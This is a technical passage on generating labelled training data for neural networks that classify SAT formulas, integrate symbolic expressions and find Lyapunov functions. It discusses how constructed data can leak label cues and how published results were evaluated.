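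Miklós Ajtai closed that gap for one family of problems in 1996. A lattice is the grid of points reached by adding and subtracting whole-number multiples of given vectors, and the task is to find a short nonzero vector in it. Ajtai's random lattices come from arithmetic with remainders. In a toy version, someone draws the random digits 3, 8, 6 and 9, secretly chooses 3, 6 and 9, which add up to 18, and appends a 2 to bring the total to 20. The published list is 3, 8, 6, 9, 2, and the task is to combine these numbers, with small coefficients, into a multiple of 10. The planted answer need not be the only one, since 8 + 2 also works. The coefficients that give multiples of 10 form a lattice, and the secret choice is a short vector in it. The real construction uses columns of large numbers instead of digits. If the list is long enough, the appended column is almost uniformly random, so it does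 not stand out.

Ajtai proved that a program that finds short vectors in at least half of these random lattices could be used to estimate the length of the shortest vector in any lattice to within a polynomial factor. The random instances are therefore at least as hard as the worst case of this estimation problem. This result is compatible with the theorem of Yehuda and colleagues, because nobody has shown that estimating the length this coarsely is NP-hard.

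An efficient generator can thus miss the hardest instances of an NP-hard problem and still produce instances that nobody can solve. For someone training a classifier, it matters more whether the generated instances contain cues that reveal their labels.

### Pairs that differ in one literal

Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, pointed out that it is easy to generate formulas whose satisfiability can be predicted from crude statistics, and that a network trained on them would be unlikely to work on other formulas. They tried to remove these cues by making the "yes" and "no" formulas almost identical. Their generator adds random clauses one at a time and runs the solver Minisat after each, until the formula becomes unsatisfiable. It then negates one literal in the last clause, which makes the formula satisfiable again.

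A small case shows why this works. The clauses

(a or b), (a or not b), (not a or b)

have only one solution, in which a and b are both true. Adding "(not a or not b)" removes it. In general, if the last clause makes a formula unsatisfiable, every solution of the earlier clauses must make all literals of the last clause false. Negating any one of them makes it true, and the solutions return. Here the last clause could become "(a or not b)". Both formulas in the pair have the same number of clauses, with the same variables in each, and they differ in a single "not".

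Selsam and colleagues trained on formulas with 10 to 40 variables. At 40 variables, a formula has almost 200 clauses and about a thousand literals, so both members of a pair have nearly the same number of clauses and negations. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads its input in sequence, did not get above 50% accuracy even on the formulas it was trained on.

Their network, NeuroSAT, treats the formula as a graph in which each literal is linked to its negation and to the clauses that contain it. Every literal and clause has a list of 128 numbers. In each round, the network updates each clause's numbers using those of its literals, then updates each literal's numbers using those of its clauses and its negation. After 26 rounds, the network computes a numerical vote for each literal and averages the votes to get its prediction. Reordering the clauses or renaming the variables does not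 change the prediction, so the network cannot use shortcuts based on position.

After training on millions of formulas, NeuroSAT correctly classified 85% of new 40-variable formulas, including 96% of the unsatisfiable ones and 73% of the satisfiable ones. On most formulas, its votes start at "unsatisfiable" with low confidence. If the formula is satisfiable, the votes may then change abruptly to a confident "satisfiable", and when they do, the numbers attached to the literals nearly always form two clusters. Selsam and colleagues found satisfying assignments for 70% of the satisfiable formulas by setting one cluster to true and the other to false.

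These assignments are better evidence than the 85%, because a network could use a shortcut to get the label right but not to find an assignment that makes 200 clauses true. The 70% is almost all of the 73% that the network labelled "satisfiable", so it had found a solution in nearly every such case.

The procedure also worked on larger and different problems. NeuroSAT solved 25% of the satisfiable formulas with 200 variables when it ran for four times as many rounds as in training, compared with under 10% without the extra rounds. Selsam and colleagues also tested it on 4,888 satisfiable formulas that encode questions about small graphs, such as whether three colours are enough to give every pair of connected nodes different colours. They could read off solutions for 85% of these formulas after 512 rounds. They conceded that NeuroSAT was still vastly less reliable than the best conventional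 solvers.

*Concept Learning in the Wild* (2024) reconstructs the trained NeuroSAT network as an ordinary algorithm. The algorithm begins with the majority vote from the previous section. For the first 30 rounds, it flips tens of variables per round by a rule the paper does not identify. It then behaves like a variant of WalkSAT, changing fewer than two variables per round on average. The same majority vote can recover information about the assignment hidden in a naively planted formula, so a test on such formulas would have overstated NeuroSAT's ability.

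### The same network on planted contradictions

Selsam and colleagues then trained the same architecture on formulas with a planted contradiction. Each unsatisfiable formula contained one of three small unsatisfiable cores, which are sets of clauses that cannot all be true at once. The clauses "a", "b" and "(not a or not b)" form one core, which encodes the fact that two pigeons cannot have separate holes if there is only one hole. The largest core has nine clauses and does the same for three pigeons and two holes.

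Selsam and colleagues kept the formulas in pairs. The satisfiable formula in each pair contained the same core as the other, but with one literal negated, so the two again differed in a single "not". The network, which they called NeuroUNSAT, reached 100% on the test set, seemingly by recognising the three cores. On satisfiable formulas it checked the altered core, which did not match the pattern. They did not expect it to recognise other cores, since as far as they knew it was memorising particular patterns.

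Pairing protects only against cues spread over the whole formula. In the original data, the literal that decided the answer could be anywhere, and its effect depended on all the other clauses. In the planted data, its effect depended on at most nine clauses, which always had one of three shapes, so the task that produced the higher score was also easier.

### A benchmark with solver-made labels

*G4SATBench* (Li, Guo and Si, 2023) compared several such networks on seven families of formulas. A solver supplied the labels, and each family had 80,000 training pairs at each of two difficulty levels. On easy random 3-SAT, with at most 40 variables, the networks scored 94 to 96%. At the medium level, with 40 to 200 variables, they scored 83 to 85% on random 3-SAT and 66 to 78% on the one-literal pairs. Li and colleagues attribute the lower scores on the one-literal pairs to the close similarity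 between the two formulas in each pair.

They also trained networks to output a satisfying assignment. The results roughly indicate how much of a classifier's accuracy could come from finding solutions. If a network labelled formulas "satisfiable" only when it had found a solution, and all others "unsatisfiable", its accuracy on a balanced test set would be 50% plus half the share of satisfiable formulas it solved. The table makes this comparison for the NeuroSAT architecture at the medium level. The last column is calculated from the one before it.

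| Family of formulas | Classified correctly | Satisfiable formulas solved | Accuracy from solving alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-literal pairs | 78.0% | 37.3% | 68.6% |
| Random 3-SAT | 84.9% | 41.6% | 70.8% |
| Community structure | 99.6% | 70.8% | 85.4% |
| Popularity and similarity | 96.8% | 71.0% | 85.5% |
| Dominating set | 99.7% | 96.2% | 98.1% |
| Vertex cover | 99.8% | 96.0% | 98.0% |

In the two families meant to imitate industrial formulas (community structure and popularity-similarity), classification accuracy is 11 to 14 points higher than solving would explain. The classifier probably also relies on some statistic of the formulas. The comparison is indirect, because Li and colleagues trained the classifier separately from the network that finds satisfying assignments, and the classifier may find solutions that the other network misses. Still, the gap suggests that labeling formulas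 with a solver does not remove cues either, since the sampling method can introduce its own.

Networks trained on one family usually did poorly on the others. Those trained on the one-literal pairs transferred best, as one would expect if they had fewer cues to rely on.

When Li and colleagues trained the network to reproduce one particular assignment per formula, it solved none of the medium formulas with community structure. It solved 70.8% of them when the training objective accepted any assignment that satisfied the clauses. They suspect that a single recorded solution is a misleading target when a formula has many.

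### Labelled formulas without a solver

Gal and colleagues do not use a solver. They build both kinds of formula around an answer and match the formulas to a benchmark, so that a network trained on them can be useful on that benchmark. The matching relies on slack, the number of true literals in a clause beyond the one needed to make it true. Under the assignment "x₁ true, x₂ false, x₃ true", for example, the clause "(x₁ or not x₂ or not x₃)" has two true literals and so a slack of 1, while "(x₂ or x₃)" has a slack of 0.

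To make a satisfiable formula, the generator works as follows.

1. It picks a random assignment A.
2. For each clause, it draws a length from the benchmark's distribution of lengths. It then picks that many variables, favouring those positions that occur often in the benchmark.
3. It draws a slack s from the slack distribution of the benchmark's satisfiable formulas.
4. It chooses the signs so that exactly s + 1 of the literals are true under A.

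Every clause has at least one true literal, so A satisfies the formula. The balanced and deceptive formulas of the previous section also control how many literals are true in each clause, but they do so to hide the assignment, whereas here the proportions are copied from a benchmark. With three literals per clause, a literal agrees with A with probability (1 + average slack)/3. The majority vote gives no information about A only when the average slack is exactly 0.5, which makes this probability 1/2.

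To build an unsatisfiable formula, the generator starts with a core. It picks w variables, where w is the most common clause length, and adds all 2ʷ clauses on them, one for each combination of signs. For w = 2, these are the four clauses on a and b from the earlier example. Whatever values the variables take, one clause has all its literals false, so no assignment satisfies the core. The generator then fills up the formula with more clauses as before, drawing slacks from the benchmark's unsatisfiable formulas. Extra clauses cannot make an unsatisfiable formula satisfiable, so the label is certain.

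At 250 variables, the new method is 438 times faster than the solver, CaDiCaL, according to the timings in the first section. The paper also reports speed-ups of about a million at 500 variables and a hundred trillion at 1,000, but these figures use solver times extrapolated from smaller formulas. At 50 variables, the solver took 2.26 milliseconds and the new method 1.81, so a solver would have been almost as fast for the easy benchmark formulas, which have at most 40 variables.

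The method also needs some initial labels from a solver, because the slack distributions for satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas come from the benchmark's labelled training set. That set can be small, and the version used here has 1,600 formulas at each of the two levels.

### A scan that finds every planted core

Every unsatisfiable formula from this generator contains all 2ʷ sign patterns on some set of w variables. In 3-SAT, that means eight clauses on the same three variables. No satisfiable formula can contain all eight, because no assignment satisfies them all. A program can therefore label the constructed data perfectly by grouping the clauses by their variables and checking whether any group has all eight patterns. It reads the formula only once and does not have to search for an assignment.

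The core is easy to spot even without checking the signs. A random formula with 250 variables and 1,064 clauses has about 565,000 pairs of clauses and 2.6 million possible sets of three variables, so on average only 0.2 pairs share the same three variables. The planted core adds 28 such pairs.

The scan would label every formula in the benchmark "satisfiable" and score 50%. The contradictions in random unsatisfiable formulas come from many clauses spread over many variables, and such formulas practically never contain all eight patterns on the same three variables. A network could still learn a version of the scan, since NeuroUNSAT learned to recognise cores of three to nine clauses and the eight patterns form a core of eight.

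A planted contradiction need not be this visible. Consider the following eight clauses.

(a or b or d), (a or b or not d), (a or not b or e), (a or not b or not e),
(not a or c or f), (not a or c or not f), (not a or not c or g), (not a or not c or not g)

The first two clauses imply "a or b" and the next two imply "a or not b", so these four force a to be true. The other four force it to be false in the same way. The contradiction now spans seven variables, and no three of them appear together with more than two sign patterns. The scan misses it, though a program that looks for pairs of clauses on the same three variables would still find some of these pairs.

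Factoring can hide a contradiction more thoroughly. A formula that encodes p × q = 143 and restricts p to the numbers from 2 to 10 is unsatisfiable, because the only prime factors of 143 are 11 and 13. With large primes, the person who chose them still knows the label, but nobody else has a fast way to find it. But such formulas look nothing like random 3-SAT, so they would not help a network meant for the benchmark.

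### Transfer to solver-labelled formulas

Gal and colleagues tested their networks on benchmark formulas that a solver had labelled. Their main network, trained on 10,000 constructed formulas, classified 64.0% of the easy 3-SAT test set correctly. Accuracy was 60.5% without the network's special component, which feeds back to the variables a measure of how far each clause is from being satisfied. The test set has 200 formulas, so the difference is seven formulas and could be due to chance. The 64.0% is clearly above the 50% expected from guessing.

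This result is far below the 94 to 96% that Li and colleagues report for easy 3-SAT. They trained their networks on sixteen times as many formulas, 160,000 from the benchmark's own generator, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of constructing the data.

Matching the training data to the benchmark seems to matter. When Gal and colleagues trained the network on generic planted data, its accuracy on the benchmark stayed close to chance however much data they added, possibly because their generic generator plants an assignment only in the satisfiable formulas and fills the unsatisfiable ones with random clauses. The signs of each variable are then more imbalanced in the satisfiable formulas, and a network could learn to label formulas by that imbalance. The matched generator plants an assignment in the filler clauses of both kinds of formula, which removes much of this difference but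 leaves the difference in the core.

Most of their other results give the share of clauses satisfied by the assignments that the networks propose. After 10,000 constructed formulas, the main network satisfied 94.2% of the clauses in satisfiable formulas from the easy test set. A random assignment satisfies 87.5%, and the majority vote satisfies about 94%. At 4.28 clauses per variable, the average for the medium formulas, a variable appears about 12.8 times, and about 7.8 of those appearances (61%) have its more common sign. A clause fails under the vote only if all three of its literals have the less common sign, which happens about 0.39³ = 6% of the time. The result is nearly the same for the easy formulas. Since the network receives the number of positive and negative appearances of each variable as input, it could have reached 94.2% just by comparing the two.

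The same comparison applies to the other networks. On medium 3-SAT, QuerySAT levelled off at about 94.4% of clauses satisfied. NLocalSAT, an extension of NeuroSAT, rose from 94.4% with 250 training formulas to 99.0% with 10,000, so it had learned something beyond what the vote provides. A formula counts as solved only when every clause is satisfied, and at 99% a formula with 500 clauses still has about five violated. Adding 40,000 constructed formulas to the benchmark's own training set raised the main network's share from 94.3% to 95.1% on easy formulas and from 94.2% to 95.1% on medium ones.

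These results do not rule out the scan. A network that relied on it alone would have scored 50% on the benchmark, so the 64% must come at least partly from other features. But a network could use the core when there is one and weaker cues when there is not. It would then score very well on constructed formulas and modestly on the benchmark. Gal and colleagues report no accuracy on held-out constructed formulas, which would reveal such a gap, and no test with the core removed. They acknowledge that models may overfit to artifacts of the generation algorithm.

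Separate benchmark accuracies for the two classes would help decide the matter, since a network that answers "unsatisfiable" only when it finds a core would label too many unsatisfiable formulas "satisfiable". Constructed test formulas whose contradiction has another shape, such as the one on seven variables above, would also help. Their labels are just as certain, and a network that recognises only the eight sign patterns would misclassify them.

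## Symbolic integration learned from derivatives

A network that writes out a formula is easier to check than one that answers yes or no. In symbolic integration, the task is to find a formula F whose derivative is a given formula f. We can check a proposed F without a reference answer by differentiating it and comparing the result with f.

### Why only one direction is easy

Differentiation is mechanical because every way of building a formula has its own rule. The derivative of a product uv is u′v + uv′, and the derivative of u(v(x)) is u′(v(x)) · v′(x). A program applies the rules one at a time, from the outside of the formula inwards, until only x and numbers are left to differentiate.

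Integration has no such rules for products and nested functions. The integrals of eˣ and x² are simple, but no combination of the usual functions has the derivative exp(x²). A function is elementary if it consists of finitely many arithmetic operations, roots, exponentials, logarithms, trigonometric functions and their inverses. The Risch algorithm, which modern integration software relies on, takes more than 100 pages to describe in full, and no current program implements all of it. As Davis (2019) notes in *The Use of Deep Learning for Symbolic Integration*, no program can decide for every elementary function whether its integral is also elementary.

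To check F, a program must differentiate it and decide whether the result equals f, though the two expressions may look quite different. No method can decide this for all formulas, but in practice it is usually straightforward.

### Three generators

Lample and Charton trained their transformer on pairs from three sources, including the forward and backward generation described in the first section. Forward generation used SymPy, a free algebra program, as its solver. One forward pair has the problem x(x + 4)/(x + 2) and the answer x²/2 + 2x − 4 log(x + 2).

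One backward pair has the answer x tan²(x) and, as its problem, the derivative tan²(x) + 2x tan(x)/cos²(x).

Their third source is integration by parts, which is the product rule read backwards. If F and G have the derivatives f and g, then

∫Fg = FG − ∫fG.

When the dataset already contains the integral of fG, this formula gives the integral of Fg without a solver. For example, if F = x and G = −cos(x), then fG = −cos(x), whose integral is known, and the formula gives sin(x) − x cos(x) as the integral of x sin(x). This new pair can then help produce others, such as the integral of x² cos(x), which in turn helps produce the integral of x³ sin(x).

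Backward generation almost never produces x³ sin(x), simple as it looks, because its integral is

−x³ cos(x) + 3x² sin(x) + 6x cos(x) − 6 sin(x).

The generator would have to draw these 15 operators, or an equivalent formula, by chance and with every coefficient right. If the last term were −5 sin(x), the derivative would be x³ sin(x) + cos(x), which is a different problem. Lample and Charton estimate that there are about 10³⁴ possible expressions, and they drew 40 million.

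The sources differ in the lengths of their formulas. The network reads and writes formulas as sequences of tokens, each an operator, variable, sign or digit.

| | Forward | Backward | By parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 20 million | 40 million | 20 million |
| Average problem length (tokens) | 18.9 | 70.2 | 17.5 |
| Average answer length (tokens) | 49.6 | 21.3 | 26.4 |

Derivatives are long because differentiation rules copy parts of the original function. Davis gives the example of sin(sin(sin(sin(x)))), which takes five tokens. Its derivative, a product of four cosines, takes 17. Forward problems are short partly because long random functions rarely have an elementary integral.

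### Accuracy within and across generators

The network can return a single answer or a ranked list of candidates. Lample and Charton count a problem as solved if any candidate has the correct derivative. This is reasonable because a user could run the same check. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved with 50 candidates.

| Training data | Forward test | Backward test | By-parts test |
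|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 96.2 | 17.2 | 88.9 |
| Backward | 27.5 | 99.7 | 59.2 |
| Backward and by parts | 56.1 | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| All three | 94.3 | 99.7 | 99.7 |

Barket, England and Gerhard (2023) quote the 17.2% figure in *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions*. When allowed one answer per problem instead of 50, the forward-trained network solved 10.9% of the backward problems, and the backward-trained network solved 18.9% of the forward problems.

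Lample and Charton attribute the drop to length. A network trained on backward data learns that integration makes formulas shorter, which is wrong for most forward problems. The by-parts results fit this explanation, since those problems are about as short as forward ones and the forward-trained network solved 88.9% of them. But the generators also produce different kinds of functions, and the test does not separate the effect of that difference from the effect of length.

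Mixing the sources closes most of the gap, but all three test sets come from generators that also supplied the training data. Barket and colleagues doubt that mixing removes the overfitting, since the network may just learn the patterns of each source.

The forward-trained network solved some problems that SymPy, which had produced its training labels, could not. For example, it found that the integral of x²(tan²(x) + 1) + 2x tan(x) + 1 is x² tan(x) + x. Such successes were exceptions, and SymPy solved more of the backward test problems overall, 30% compared with the network's 17.2%.

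### The comparison with Mathematica

In 2019, Lample and Charton reported that their network outperformed commercial algebra software. On 500 backward problems, its first answer was correct 98.4% of the time. Mathematica solved 84.0% within 30 seconds per problem, Maple 67.4% and Matlab 65.2%. Allowing Mathematica three minutes raised its score only to 84.6%. It was still running on another 1.6%, so more time could have raised its score to 86.2% at most.

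They left out forward problems because an algebra program had already solved every one of them. But backward problems favour the network, which had trained on 40 million of the same kind. One problem that Mathematica failed to solve was

(16x³ − 42x² + 2x) / √(1 − x⁴ + 28x⁵ − 204x⁶ + 112x⁷ − 16x⁸).

The expression under the root is 1 − (4x⁴ − 14x³ + x²)² with the square multiplied out, and the difficulty lay in recognising that square. Once Lample and Charton wrote the expression in its unexpanded form, Mathematica found the answer, arcsin(4x⁴ − 14x³ + x²).

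Mathematica did much better on a test set that Kubota, Tokuoka and colleagues (2021) built for *Symbolic integration by integrating learning models with different strengths and weaknesses*. They made 12,122 pairs by systematically multiplying elementary functions, and kept 2,425 for testing. Mathematica solved 98.30% of these. Their best single network, an LSTM, solved 98.80%, about 12 more problems, while a transformer using Lample and Charton's way of writing formulas solved 97.48%. The networks had fewer than 10,000 training pairs, so their scores are weak evidence about the 2019 network. But Mathematica was not trained on either set, and its scores on the two sets differed by 14 points, far more than the gap between it and any of these networks on the new set.

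### Davis's objections

Davis reviewed the work within weeks of its release and called the result impressive but the claim about Mathematica greatly overstated. He thought the comparison showed that the network was very good at integrating enormously long expressions that happen to have much shorter integrals. He found it understandable that the makers of algebra software had not prioritized such problems.

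His other objections concern problems that the generators leave out. One example is

∫ (sin²(exp(eˣ)) + cos²(exp(eˣ))) dx.

The integrand equals 1, so the answer is x. Backward generation cannot produce this problem because the derivative of x is 1, and nothing in the procedure replaces 1 with a complicated equivalent. Forward generation could produce it only by an extremely unlikely draw. Charton told Davis that the system did not simplify its input and would not have solved such problems. Davis thought this was easy to fix, either by running a simplifier first or by adding a program that turns simple training problems into complicated equivalents.

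The training set contains only problems that have elementary integrals, and this gap is harder to fill. If someone slightly changes a backward problem, the new function almost certainly has no elementary integral, but the network still returns a formula. Davis expected it to answer nearly all large random problems wrongly, where Mathematica would return no answer or run out of time. With a good enough simplifier, a user could find the wrong answers by differentiating them, but would still not know whether an elementary integral exists.

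Davis also suggested, but did not test, that the network may rely on an artifact of generating problems by differentiation. The derivative of f(g(h(x))) is a product of three factors, and a differentiation program probably always writes them in the same order. If the network relies on that order, it may fail on the other five.

### Small changes and sums

In *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models*, Welleck, West and colleagues (2021) tested the released network that Lample and Charton had trained on all three sources, using problems close to ones it could already solve. In the table, k₁ and k₂ are random whole numbers up to 100, a range that covers more than 99% of the positive integers in a sample of the training data.

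| Problem | First answer wrong | All 10 candidates wrong |
|---|---|---|
| k₁ ln(k₂x) | 0% | 0% |
| k₁ cos(k₂x) | 28.2% | 20.7% |
| k₁x⁴² | 45.5% | 6.1% |
| Sum of two functions it had integrated | 15.0% | 14.5% |
| Sum of four such functions | 79.2% | 69.0% |
| Functions with 35 operators | 59.2% | 49.0% |

The logarithm k₁ ln(k₂x) is easy to integrate because the answer, k₁x(ln(k₂x) − 1), only requires copying k₁ and k₂ into a template. Integrating the cosine k₁ cos(k₂x) requires dividing k₁ by k₂. The network integrated 30 cos(39x) correctly as (10/13) sin(39x), but for 17 cos(83x) it gave (1/17) sin(83x) instead of (17/83) sin(83x).

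Failures on sums are more surprising, since the integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals. The functions in the table came from the validation set, and Welleck and colleagues excluded long ones to keep the sums within the lengths seen in training. In a separate test on powers of x, the network integrated x²⁰⁹ and x⁷⁶⁴ but not x²⁰⁹ + x⁷⁶⁴. This failure is weaker evidence because exponents that large were rare in the training data. The results on functions with 35 operators are also weaker evidence, because the training generator stopped at 15.

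A wider search for candidates would not have fixed most of the errors. Welleck and colleagues found that in 91.6% of the cases where the network's first answer to a forward validation problem was wrong, the network had scored that answer above the correct one.

They also wrote a genetic algorithm that repeatedly alters problems and keeps those the network fails to solve. These included integrals of some constants. For −104, whose integral is −104x, the network returned x² + 2x − (x + 25)², which simplifies to −48x − 625.

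These failures do not show that backward generation was at fault, because the network also trained on forward and by-parts data. Welleck and colleagues suggest that even tens of millions of pairs contain too few examples of any one type, such as k₁ cos(k₂x), to force the network to learn the general rule. Each type is just as rare in a test set from the same generators, so the test set seldom exposes the problem.

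### Near-duplicates in the test data

Another concern is that a test problem may differ from a training problem only in its numbers. Piotrowski, Urban and colleagues replaced every number in Lample and Charton's data with the same symbol, ignored signs, and looked for matches. According to Barket and colleagues, 35% of the forward problems, 75% of the backward ones and 24% of the by-parts ones were unique.

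If these shares apply to the test sets behind the published scores, near-duplicates explain only a small part of those scores. Even if the network solved every backward test problem that had a near-duplicate in training, it must have solved 99.6% of the rest to reach 99.7% overall. The same calculation for the forward-trained network on forward problems gives at least 89%. The errors on k₁ cos(k₂x) also show that a near-duplicate does not reveal the whole answer, though it may reveal the form, leaving only the numbers to work out.

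### Generators built on the theory of integration

Barket and colleagues wanted problems that are certain to have an elementary integral, without the length patterns and near-duplicates of the earlier data. They started from Liouville's theorem, which says that if f has an elementary integral, the integral has the form

v₀ + c₁ log(v₁) + … + cₘ log(vₘ),

where the c's are constants and the v's contain only the kinds of function already present in f. The Risch algorithm uses this to find integrals. Barket and colleagues use it to find out which problems have one.

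For fractions, their generator picks a denominator and leaves the numerator unknown. It then computes a polynomial from the fraction, called the Trager–Rothstein resultant. The fraction has an elementary integral exactly when all roots of this polynomial are constant. For a(x)/(log(x) + 1), the only root is x·a(x). If a(x) = 1, the root is x, which is not constant, so 1/(log(x) + 1) has no elementary integral. If a(x) = 5/x, the root is 5 and the integral is 5 log(log(x) + 1).

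A denominator with several factors works the same way. For (log(x) + 1)(log(x) − 3), the generator can give each factor the numerator 1/x and add the two fractions, which makes the problem

2(log(x) − 1) / (x(log(x) + 1)(log(x) − 3)).

Its integral is log(log(x) + 1) + log(log(x) − 3). If a factor is squared, the generator has more freedom, because it can choose one numerator almost arbitrarily and adjust another to match. For example, if it chooses x/log²(x), it must add −2x/log(x). The sum integrates to −x²/log(x).

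Barket and colleagues concede that for polynomials in log(x) or eˣ, the method is no better than differentiating a random polynomial. It does not yet cover roots such as √x, which Lample and Charton's generators include. For denominators with irreducible factors of degree three or more, it finds only some of the possible numerators.

The 2024 paper *The Liouville Generator for Producing Integrable Expressions* follows a variant of the Risch algorithm called the Parallel Risch algorithm and builds directly on Liouville's formula. Choosing the terms in the formula produces a problem along with its integral. For example, v₀ = x², v₁ = log(x) + 1 and c₁ = 3 give the problem 2x + 3/(x(log(x) + 1)), whose integral is x² + 3 log(log(x) + 1).

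Differentiation could in principle also produce all these pairs, if the generator happened to draw the right integral. The theory changes how often each kind of problem appears, rather than overcoming a hard limit like the one the theorem on efficient generators sets for NP-hard yes-or-no problems.

To measure the effect, Barket and colleagues counted the pairs in which problem and answer differ by fewer than ten tokens. These made up 29% of forward pairs, 9% of backward pairs, 65% of by-parts pairs and 86% of their own. They also report that 97% of their pairs remained unique after they replaced the numbers. However, they looked for repeats among 10,000 pairs, and repeats are much more likely in Lample and Charton's training sets, which contain tens of millions.

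Similar lengths may not be the right goal either, because a network could learn the pattern that an integral is about as long as its problem. Maplesoft, the company behind Maple, keeps a collection of test integrals that has grown partly out of users' requests and bug reports. In the 8,174 cases where both the problem and the answer are elementary, the problem averages 2.6 operands and the answer 6.5. Long answers to short questions thus seem common among the problems that Maple's users care about, as they are in forward data.

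### Choosing a method instead of writing the answer

Most later research uses networks to guide algebra software, according to Shafiq, England and Zaidi (2026), in *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra*. They explain that people use such software because its answers are exact, and a network cannot guarantee that. (A network that guesses has more to offer where no general method exists, as in the stability problems of the next section.)

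Maple tries its 12 integration methods in a fixed order until one succeeds, so its answer may be needlessly long. In 2024, Barket and co-authors trained LSTMs to predict which method would give the shortest answer. Constructing the integrals ensures that they are solvable but doesn't provide the label, which is now the best method. The researchers can find that only by running the methods and comparing their output. They trained on data from Lample and Charton's generators and both theory-based ones. The networks did better with formulas represented as trees instead of sequences, but they still had problems generalising to an independent test set from Maplesoft. *Tree-Based Deep Learning for Ranking Symbolic Integration Algorithms* (2025) continues this work.

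Sharma and colleagues, also in 2024, trained a network to choose the next rule in a step-by-step integration, using two million examples from runs of SymPy's step-by-step function. When the network chose the rules, the function needed about a sixth as many steps and solved some problems it had failed on before. A bad choice cannot produce a wrong integral, because SymPy detects when a rule does not apply.

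General-purpose language models now also write out integrations step by step, but Shafiq and colleagues note that nothing validates the individual steps. They add that the field still has no agreed benchmark for symbolic integration. Candidates include Maplesoft's tests and the more than 72,000 problems that accompany the rule-based integrator RUBI, many of them from textbooks and papers. Both sets are too small to train a large network but could test one on problems that no training-data generator produced.

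## Training data for Lyapunov functions, which no general method can find

Forward generation was possible for integrals because algebra software can solve many of them, but it mostly fails for Lyapunov functions, which prove that a system changing over time is stable. Aleksandr Lyapunov introduced them in 1892, and mathematicians still have no general method for finding one.

### What a Lyapunov function proves

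A dynamical system gives the rate of change of each variable in terms of the current values of all of them. In this example, a prime marks the rate of change over time:

x′ = −x + y
y′ = −x − y

Both rates are zero at x = y = 0, so a system that starts there stays there. This equilibrium is stable if we can keep the system as close to it as we like, for all future time, by starting it close enough.

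Solving the equations would show whether the system is stable, but few systems have solutions that anyone can write down. Lyapunov's method instead uses a function V(x, y) that works like the height of a bowl. V must be zero at the origin and positive everywhere else, and it must grow without limit far from the origin. It must also never increase as the system moves, which keeps the system from climbing out of the bowl.

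Nobody has to solve the equations to check the last condition, because V changes at the rate

V′ = (∂V/∂x) · x′ + (∂V/∂y) · y′.

The two partial derivatives make up the gradient ∇V, a vector that points in the direction in which V increases fastest. If f is the pair (x′, y′), the condition is ∇V · f ≤ 0. For V = x² + y², ∇V · f = 2x(−x + y) + 2y(−x − y) = −2x² − 2y², which is never positive, so the system is stable.

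V is therefore a certificate of stability. A stable system can have infinitely many, and 3x² + 3y² also works here.

### Why forward generation fails

Most randomly drawn systems are unstable. Even in the one-variable system x′ = x, solutions grow exponentially from any starting point except zero. No general method can determine whether a given system is stable or find a Lyapunov function V for one that is.

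Small polynomial systems are a partial exception. A sum of squares can't be negative, so a program can search for a polynomial V such that both V and −∇V · f are sums of squares. SOSTOOLS is the standard software for this. The search takes much more computation as systems grow, and it misses stable systems that have no such V, such as x′ = −x + xy, y′ = −y, which has no polynomial Lyapunov function.

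Alfarano and colleagues used this kind of search to make forward data, mainly for testing. Finding 100,000 systems with their Lyapunov functions took 4,620 processor hours, or almost three minutes each. Their backward generator made a million systems in 210 hours, less than a second each.

### Building a system around V

The backward generator works as follows.

1. It draws a random V with two parts. One part has its only minimum at the origin. The other is typically a sum of squares, which is never negative but may be zero elsewhere too.
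2. It computes the gradient ∇V.
3. It takes −∇V, which points straight downhill, and multiplies each component by the square of a random function h. Some of these functions are zero.
4. It makes vectors orthogonal to ∇V, which point along the side of the bowl, neither up nor down. To get one, it picks two components of ∇V, swaps them, changes the sign of one and sets all other components to zero. It multiplies each vector by a random function g and adds the results to the system.
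5. It multiplies out and simplifies the equations.

A small case fits on the page. Let the two parts of V be x² + y² and (x + y)², so that

V = 2x² + 2xy + 2y² and ∇V = (4x + 2y, 2x + 4y).

With h = 1 for the first component and h = x for the second, step 3 gives (−4x − 2y, −2x³ − 4x²y). The orthogonal vector is (2x + 4y, −4x − 2y), and multiplying it by g = y gives (2xy + 4y², −4xy − 2y²). The sum is the finished system:

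x′ = −4x − 2y + 2xy + 4y²
y′ = −2x³ − 4x²y − 4xy − 2y²

The orthogonal part adds nothing to ∇V · f, which leaves

∇V · f = −(4x + 2y)² − x²(2x + 4y)².

This is never positive, so V is a Lyapunov function for the system. At x = y = 1, for example, x′ = 0, y′ = −12 and the gradient of V is (6, 6), so V falls at a rate of 72, which matches the formula.

### Clues that the generator could leave

A simpler generator would use f = −∇V. This would satisfy the condition, since ∇V · f = −‖∇V‖², but make the task much easier. With the V above, the system would be x′ = −4x − 2y, y′ = −2x − 4y, and integrating the right-hand sides recovers V. A network trained on such data could learn integration and nothing about stability. The random factors and orthogonal terms prevent this. They also make the data more varied, because any f with ∇V · f ≤ 0 is the sum of a part along the gradient and a part orthogonal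 to it.

The orthogonal terms can also reveal V. The textbook way to produce orthogonal directions is to compute vectors of length 1, which requires dividing by ‖∇V‖, the length of the gradient. In the example, this would put √(20x² + 32xy + 20y²) into the denominators of an otherwise polynomial system, and simplification would almost never remove it. A network could use the root to recover the gradient, and then V. Swapping two components of the gradient avoids the division, and the resulting vectors still cover every orthogonal direction wherever the gradient is not zero. *Discovering Lyapunov functions with transformers*, an earlier workshop paper by Alfarano, Charton and Hayat, explains that vectors that simplify well but cover only some directions would produce less diverse systems, and the network would then fail on systems from other sources.

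Degrees can also give V away. In the worked example, the cubic terms of y′ are exactly −x² times the second component of the gradient, because g has a lower degree than h². For polynomial systems, the generator therefore limits the degree of h to half the maximum degree of g. With g = 1 + xy, the example becomes

x′ = −2x + 2y + 2x²y + 4xy²
y′ = −4x − 2y − 2x³ − 8x²y − 2xy²

and the downhill and sideways contributions merge in both the linear and the cubic terms.

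Alfarano and colleagues argue for these precautions but did not train a network on data without them, so nobody knows how much each one matters. As indirect evidence, they report that their network scored 73% on systems from the sum-of-squares search. They reason that a network that had only learned to invert the generator would score close to zero there. Theirs must therefore have learned something that carries over to those systems, but it could still be using leftover clues on constructed systems, where its score was higher.

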